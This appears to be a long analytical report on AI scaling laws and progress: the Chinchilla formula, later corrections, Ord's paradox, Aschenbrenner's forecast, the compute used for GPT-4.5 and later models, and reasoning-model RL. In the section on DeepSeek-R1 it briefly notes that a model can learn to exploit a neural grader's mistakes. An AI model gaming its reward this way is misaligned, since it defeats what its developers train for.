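
L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its dataset become, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text.

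They tried three ways of finding the best balance, and all three indicated that model size and text should grow at roughly equal rates. The existing large models were therefore much too big for the text they had seen. To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. With the corrected constants that other researchers published in 2024, the formula gives these losses:

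| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

GPT-3 was trained on different text, so its row is only illustrative. Still, the table shows how a method can seem to be giving diminishing returns when only one of its inputs is. A model 60 per cent larger than GPT-3 gains almost nothing from the same amount of text, because most of the remaining penalty comes from the limited text.

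Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 per cent in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. The basic method was unchanged, so this gain came from better use of the same compute.

### What later work revised

Two groups have traced why the first scaling law gave such large model sizes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy with the Chinchilla result to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the original experiment and corrected it step by step. At first, the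 best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. Counting the last layer's computation reduced the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up at the start of training reduced it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value.

Hoffmann and colleagues had made a mistake too. Their fitting program stopped too early, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published chart and found that the formula's constants didn't fit the data well. Their own fit, which the table above uses, gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the published constants imply about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the extraction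 from the same chart and confirmed that size and text should grow together, but with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than originally reported.

The 20-to-1 ratio is a rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now exceed it because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run.

A more serious problem is that these curves may be unreliable when extended far beyond the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four sets of published training results and looked for alternative curves that fit at least as well as the standard one. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run's compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 shows that a careful developer can do better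 with its own models, but a good fit to past runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord questions why anyone found these laws encouraging. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and rearranges Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to show what a given accuracy requires. Compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, text as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result each year, but by Ord's account it still grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on global problems, that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times the compute, and that one more halving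 would "probably" be the last.

The size of the paradox depends on which loss one tries to halve. Total loss includes an irreducible part, and if that part is about 1.8, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 2. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the reducible loss, meaning the total minus the irreducible part, might be a more meaningful measure. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.178 for reducible loss, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, enough to cut the reducible loss by slightly more than half if the law held. A 50-fold increase is still large, but developers exceeded it in each of the two big steps between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

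Ord argues that progress could be fast, even though each dollar bought little improvement, because spending had a lot of room to grow. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were enormous.

The arithmetic is simple. If compute is multiplied by g every year, the loss after t years is

L(t) = L₀ · g^(−0.05t)

When the budget grows fourfold each year, the loss falls by 7 per cent every year, because the exponential growth in spending offsets the diminishing returns. If the budget instead grew each year by a fixed amount equal to the starting budget, the loss would fall by 3.4 per cent in the first year and by 0.5 per cent in the tenth. The steady trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore partly reflects how fast OpenAI raised its spending.

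Cheaper computing also helps. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that scaling laws count abstract operations, so the real burden also depends on how efficiently hardware and software perform them. Users can also get more from a finished model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increases the share of a model's programs that work from about 65 to 75 per cent, and that a trillion dollars would raise it to only 90. It adds that people had already beaten those figures by using existing models more inventively.

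### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 1.3 per cent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla's accuracy on MMLU was 7.6 percentage points higher. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a better model raises the probability of the right token in those cases from 10 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002, which would be invisible on most charts even though the model has learned arithmetic.

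Long tasks magnify small improvements in per-step accuracy. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task in 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, its success rate is 82 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether such gains arrive suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei of Google and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them, smaller models lack them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. For example, if only a fully correct three-digit answer counts, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 12.5 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 51 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 86 per cent. Researchers who counted correct digits instead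 would see the improvement earlier.

Schaeffer's group makes the stronger case about many of the jumps on charts, but someone who needs the right sum still sees a sudden improvement. The loss also can't be used to predict which skill will improve next. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies drive it.

### Aschenbrenner's projection

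The best-known attempt to extrapolate from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), by a former OpenAI employee. It advised anyone surprised by AI's progress to "start counting the OOMs", meaning orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a talk announcement, summarizes the argument, in which GPT-2 had roughly a preschooler's abilities and GPT-4 those of a bright high-school student. Compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding as much again. Further gains came from "unhobbling", which means removing the obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools.

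Aschenbrenner's opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), forecast another three to six orders of magnitude of effective compute by 2027 and a second jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The resulting models would work alongside people as expert colleagues and might automate AI research. The essay named a shortage of training data as a major uncertainty.

Aschenbrenner's assumed growth rates were reasonable, but they don't quite add up to another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Compute grew by 3.7 to 4 orders of magnitude between those two models, or nearly one a year, twice the rate he assumed for the following years. Adding two orders for algorithms brings the total to nearly six. His assumed rates give slightly less than five from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. Unhobbling has to make up the difference, and it is the hardest part to measure. *Situational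 Awareness Summarized Part 1* explains that Aschenbrenner estimated its effect and converted it into effective compute. The projection also assumes that each order of magnitude brings the same gain in ability. The scaling laws predict such regular gains only for the loss, and the school comparison has no unit for checking whether they extend to anything else.

Even so, the second jump came on time by the measures available. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew about 120-fold. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it grew about 180-fold, or 75-fold at the bottom of METR's confidence interval. The two jumps are also similar in size on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues' formula converts GPT-2's time horizon to a score of about 94, 32 points below GPT-4's. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 36 points above GPT-4. GPT-2 is far weaker than the models used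 to derive the formula, so the close match may be partly luck.

A jump of that size may not produce an expert colleague, though Aschenbrenner's deadline for one is still a year away. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon was a little over one hour. An employer could give it a day's programming and get a good result about half the time, which is far beyond GPT-4 but short of a colleague who can work unsupervised. Stronger models have come out since.

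## Did larger pre-training runs stop paying off after GPT-4?

The second jump in capability came with a much smaller increase in training compute than the first. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI multiplied its training compute by at least 5,000. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Many observers concluded that larger pre-training runs had stopped paying off. To check this, we need to know how much a model improves when its developer uses the same method with more compute.

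### The slow years of 2023 and 2024

The best models without reasoning training improved very little for more than a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next model to beat it, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0 in June. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, Epoch AI puts the pace of this group at 6 points a year, less than half that of the reasoning models since. Part of the early stall may be noise. A second version of GPT-4, from June 2023, scored only 121.9, and measured from there the record rose by 8 points in a year. (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's method on 4 November 2026, so later scores may differ.)

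In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg also reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. A month later, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that pre-training as we know it would "unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research".

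The slow rise in scores is weak evidence about how much extra compute helps, because developers added so little of it in those years. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, slightly less than for GPT-4, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both estimates are rough, and Epoch AI inferred them from the models' benchmark scores, so they can't be used to test how much compute improves those scores. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which also suggests that its training run was modest.

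A sceptic can answer that companies did train larger models but were too disappointed to release them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. But progress without reasoning training had already sped up by the time of the press reports. The record rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.2 in December, more than it had in the previous 15 months.

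### GPT-4.5, the nearest thing to an experiment

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It hasn't published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run achieved 40 per cent of that, which is typical, it used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 29 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

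The company's own target falls within this range. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one was large enough. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* also puts the increase at about tenfold, compared with roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

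Pearce and Song's exponent implies that ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about a third, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowered it by slightly more than half. The scaling law therefore predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4. In OpenAI's launch figures, it scored 71 per cent on the GPQA science questions, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o, the model most people were using. On the AIME mathematics competition, it scored 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87 per cent on AIME, and the reasoning model o1 had reached an ECI of 142.7 two months before GPT-4.5. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o to read a prompt, and 10 times as much to write an answer.

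Many people took this as a sign that returns had collapsed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI only 3 points lower than GPT-4.5's. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model with almost the same ECI (137.5), and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within months.

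The other reading is that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as it should have, but reasoning training was a better use of the money. We can roughly test the first claim by comparing GPT-4.5's gain with the earlier gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Both steps also benefited from better algorithms, so the table includes algorithmic progress at Genewein and colleagues' rate of threefold a year.

| Step | Training compute | Better algorithms | Effective compute | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold |
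|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | ×5,000–10,000 | ×90 | ×450,000–900,000 | 32 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | ×10 | ×9 | ×90 | 11 | 6 |

Each tenfold increase in effective compute added about as many points after GPT-4 as before it. The last figure would be 7 if GPT-4.5's compute was at the low end of the estimate and 5 if it was at the high end. The comparison is crude, because GPT-2's score is converted from its time horizon and GPT-4's could be 4 or 5 points too high or too low. It makes a collapse in the gain per tenfold increase unlikely, but it couldn't detect a drop of a quarter.

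Comparing GPT-4.5 with models from around the same time removes most of the effect of algorithmic progress. GPT-4.5 was 8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 but only 3 ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet. Some of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 therefore came from Anthropic's better training recipe, which had closed most of the gap without a giant pre-training run.

The second half of the argument, that larger runs had become poor value, is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the estimate rests on limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks. If the estimate is right, a much cheaper round of post-training improved performance about as much as a tenfold larger pre-training run, and few companies would choose the larger run. OpenAI could show whether its larger run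 worked as expected by publishing GPT-4.5's loss next to a forecast, as it did for GPT-4. Until it does, the evidence better supports the view that larger runs still improved models but cost too much for the gain.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each new generation with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

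Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. If a model gets $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

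OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 itself the full reasoning training. But a large model is slow and expensive to run through practice tasks, good tasks take time to collect, and the company would have needed many experiments first. It was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Chips were also scarce. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run 100 times larger would have needed some 800,000 H100s for a similar period, according to Transformer. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve its users. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to expand its capacity tenfold each year. Releasing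 one every three years would still require almost fivefold growth each year.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Its newsletter cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training starts at one per cent of the compute used for pre-training, it would match pre-training after eight months, and expanding it further would no longer take comparatively little compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

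OpenAI kept improving its models without a new giant pre-training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* dates the company's return to full pre-training to April 2026. By then OpenAI had raised its ECI score from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 156.5 with GPT-5.4. It released GPT-6 Astra in September but does not publish its compute figures, so outsiders can't yet check Epoch AI's prediction.

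### The sceptics' case

Two weeks after GPT-5's release, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that progress had reached a plateau. In his account, larger pre-training runs had made GPT-3 and GPT-4 better at almost everything, but companies that kept scaling up after GPT-4 saw diminishing returns. They turned to post-training, which improves a model at particular kinds of task. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Benchmark scores kept rising, but he saw no more large leaps in practical ability. More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told Newport he didn't hear many companies say that 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models.

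In their 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued more generally that scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its abilities. They added that a trend can look permanent until shortly before it ends, as the rise in processors' clock speeds did in the 2000s. In December 2024, after the press reports, they wrote that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They also advised readers not to trust forecasts from industry leaders, who had changed their story within months.

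Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is some of the sceptics' best evidence. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known run. Yet its ECI was 146.9, level with OpenAI's o3 and 3 points below GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of CSET told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result", and some observers suspect that it lacked the better algorithms other companies had developed. If they are right, extra compute is a poor substitute for better algorithms. Grok 4's result doesn't show what the same compute would have achieved with those algorithms.

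Newport's use of GPT-5 has a similar weakness. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so its reception can't show that larger runs had stopped working. The size of its advance also depends on the starting point. GPT-5 gained 3 ECI points over o3, released four months earlier, but 24 over GPT-4. GPT-4 gained 22 over GPT-3, if GPT-3's time horizon is converted to an ECI score. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. OpenAI released nothing comparable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whereas users of its later models saw progress in smaller steps. Some of them may also have underrated GPT-5 because its router sends many requests to a quicker version.

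Newport was right that companies had shifted from one method to another. But he also asked whether AI might stay about as good as it was "for a while", and over the next ten months the top ECI score rose by another 12 points. Marcus's remark about companies is more persuasive on the separate question of whether the newer gains are as broad as those from pre-training.

### The larger models of 2026

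Pre-training had started to contribute again by late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 7 points higher on the ECI than Google's best model from June. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports that Google DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training. Tunguz also reports that the model had no more parameters than its predecessor. If so, Google had found a better way to pre-train a model of the same size.

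Claude Mythos Preview gives more direct evidence about size. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to a leaked draft reported by Fortune (2026), it belongs to a new tier that is larger and more expensive than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Partners pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Todd takes this as a hint that the model is about five times larger, although prices also reflect demand (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

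All figures for its training compute are guesses based on the chips Anthropic could use. Greenblatt (2026) first suggested 10²⁷ FLOP in *My picture of the present in AI*, then reduced it to 5 × 10²⁶. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic used a third of an Amazon data centre with 500,000 chips for three months, at 30 per cent of their peak speed. A reader of the essay assumed somewhat more chips and better use of them, and estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

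| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.5–1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 161 |

Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, so the last ECI figure is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview used less than three times Grok 4's compute by the upper estimate, and the same amount by the lower one. That difference is far too small to explain a 14-point gap by itself, so nine months of better methods must account for most of it.

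The size of the jump depends heavily on the comparison. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time, one up to a chosen earlier model and one from that model to Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the model chosen. The highest ratio relies on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the error bars are large because few existing tests are hard enough for Mythos Preview. In the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, one reading of Anthropic's chart puts the gain over Opus 4.6 at 8 points, an increase that had previously taken the company about six months.

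Mythos Preview was close to the industry trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models predicts a score of 159.5 for early April, with a range of 157 to 164. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 two weeks later. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had been about 2 points below the line, so part of the jump was catching up.

The cybersecurity results need similar care. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the attack's 32 steps in its best attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics also note that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

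Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. The advances could be in pre-training, post-training or both. Before the launch, Greenblatt expected much of the improvement to come from larger or better pre-training. Todd thinks the two most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large increase in compute, and warns that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute that fast.

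The best available comparison is with Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a smaller tier that Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The two models probably shared many methods, since they came from the same company at nearly the same time. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, about 5 points less than Mythos Preview. Size is the most obvious difference between them, so making models larger was probably improving results again. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the two models differed in compute, so the 5 points can't be converted into a gain per tenfold increase.

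The advantage didn't last long. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026, about the same as Mythos Preview three and a half months earlier. If Opus 5 is close in size to the earlier Opus models, better methods had made up for the difference in size by then. Still, customers were willing to pay for the larger model in the meantime, whereas they had mostly declined to pay for GPT-4.5.

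## What did reasoning models add, and are their gains running out?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the press reported disappointing results from larger pre-training runs. If reasoning training kept the best models improving after pre-training slowed, it was the kind of handover between methods that the second test is meant to detect. But its gains could also be short-lived, because developers could scale it up quickly only while it was small.

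### How a model learns from problems with known answers

OpenAI has not published its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the paper's first experiment, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning (RL) to a pre-trained model without first training it on worked solutions.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. The instructions asked only that it write out its working before its answer. A simple program then marked every attempt, comparing answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and running computer code against a set of tests. The training procedure turned each mark into an "advantage", which compares an attempt with the others at the same question:

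advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns one point. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. It never identifies which steps were good, but useful habits become more common because they appear more often in attempts that succeed.

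If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So developers need problems the model solves only some of the time, and they have to find harder ones as it improves.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to mark the reasoning problems, because a model can learn during training to exploit the marking network's mistakes. The method therefore began with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

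R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning when training R1, the model it released for general use, and trained it further on writing and other everyday tasks.

### Buying accuracy with longer answers

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. Writing out its working gives it more computation to spend on a problem, and a chance to store intermediate results and correct mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more RL and with more time to think. The gains over GPT-4o, which answers directly, were largest in mathematics and programming:

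| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile of human entrants | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88% | 92% | 91% |

The second row shows another way to use inference compute, by running the model many times and taking a vote. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring program choosing among them, o1 reached 93 per cent. Voting added only 4 points to GPT-4o's score, so extra inference compute helped much more after reasoning training than before it.

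Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that, on many reasoning tests, 100 times as much inference compute raises a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or by about 30 points for each tenfold increase. Some models' scores level off earlier.

### A jump and a steeper slope

Frontier models appear to have improved faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when pre-training slowed. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The first rises 6 points a year and the second 14.

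Reasoning training could have raised frontier scores once, after which progress continued at the old pace, or it could have made progress faster from then on. Epoch AI's lines show some of both. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a jump of about 5 points. If progress had then returned to the old pace, the record would have reached about 148 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so faster progress had added about 14 more points.

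Comparisons between versions of the same model support the estimate of the jump. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pre-trained model, scored 139.7 a month later. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model, and the one for long reasoning scored 6 points higher than the one for direct answers.

The cause of the slope is less clear. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the gain of 14 points a year also reflects everything else developers have done since, such as the better and larger pre-training runs of 2026. But reasoning at length before answering still seems to account for much of the frontier models' lead. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026, 15 points below the standard GPT-5.5 and only 6 above GPT-4.5. The two GPT-5.5 models may differ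 in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why the faster trend can seem to begin before o1

In some fits, the acceleration begins before any reasoning models were available. Two straight lines fit METR's record-setting time horizons since 2019 better than one. When the fit was repeated with a random fifth of the models left out each time, the slope usually changed around April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and almost never later than May.

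One reason is that a fit of this kind usually makes the two lines meet, so it can't show a jump. If a trend jumps upwards and also becomes steeper, the steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the old one before the jump. For example, every model on the steeper of Epoch AI's two lines is a reasoning model, and the first came out in September 2024. The lines are 4.7 points apart in that month and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so they cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024.

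Reasoning training doesn't explain all of the faster improvement. Models that don't reason at length before answering also improved faster during 2024, especially Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming. Anthropic may have used RL on programming tasks before anyone sold a reasoning model, or it may have had better training data. Given this uncertainty and the small number of data points, the date when progress sped up is weak evidence against reasoning training as the main cause, but other improvements probably contributed.

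### A small budget that could grow fast

The steeper slope might be temporary. Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) makes this argument in terms of compute. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, which came out only four months earlier.

Public figures for how much RL the early models received vary a lot. You cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL stage, about a fifth of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost at only about $1 million. For R1-Zero, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that RL used under 4 per cent of pre-training compute. RL for Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning used less than a ten-thousandth of its pre-training compute, though the model had first learned from examples written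 by a stronger reasoning model.

If RL uses a share s of the compute spent on pre-training, then multiplying RL by ten multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s):

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | ×1.09 |
| 10% | ×1.8 |
| 100% | ×5.5 |
| 1,000% | ×9.2 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute barely raises the total training budget, but one that starts when RL already uses as much compute as the rest of training makes the total five and a half times as large. Josh You expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, or about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months instead of four, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

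Josh You also noted that developers might run short of suitable training problems. But better algorithms and data might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could stay fast even after compute growth slows.

### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

Ord adds that each tenfold increase in RL buys less than it seems to. OpenAI's chart for o1 has two panels, one for RL during training and one for thinking time. In both, accuracy on AIME rises along a roughly straight line as compute is multiplied, but the RL line is only half as steep. Between about 20 and 80 per cent accuracy, the pattern is approximately:

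points gained = 30 × log₁₀(multiple of inference compute)

points gained = 15 × log₁₀(multiple of RL compute)

Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much RL. The RL figure fits a later chart, in which scores rose from about 26 to 88 per cent across o1 and o3 as RL increased 10,000-fold. These figures imply that ten times as much RL raises the score about as much as three times as much inference. This agrees with OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3, in which o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but that result can't test the relationship because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5.

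Ord then estimates how much more RL it would take to match one of the hundredfold increases in pre-training compute between earlier GPT generations. Studies of the trade-off between training and inference suggest that such an increase is worth 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's exchange rate equals 1,000,000 times more RL. Ord thinks developers had already expanded RL about a millionfold by November 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another millionfold expansion would multiply the total cost by a million. The launch chart for xAI's Grok 4 suggested that its RL had already reached that level. Expanding it a millionfold again would take five new data centres for every chip in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

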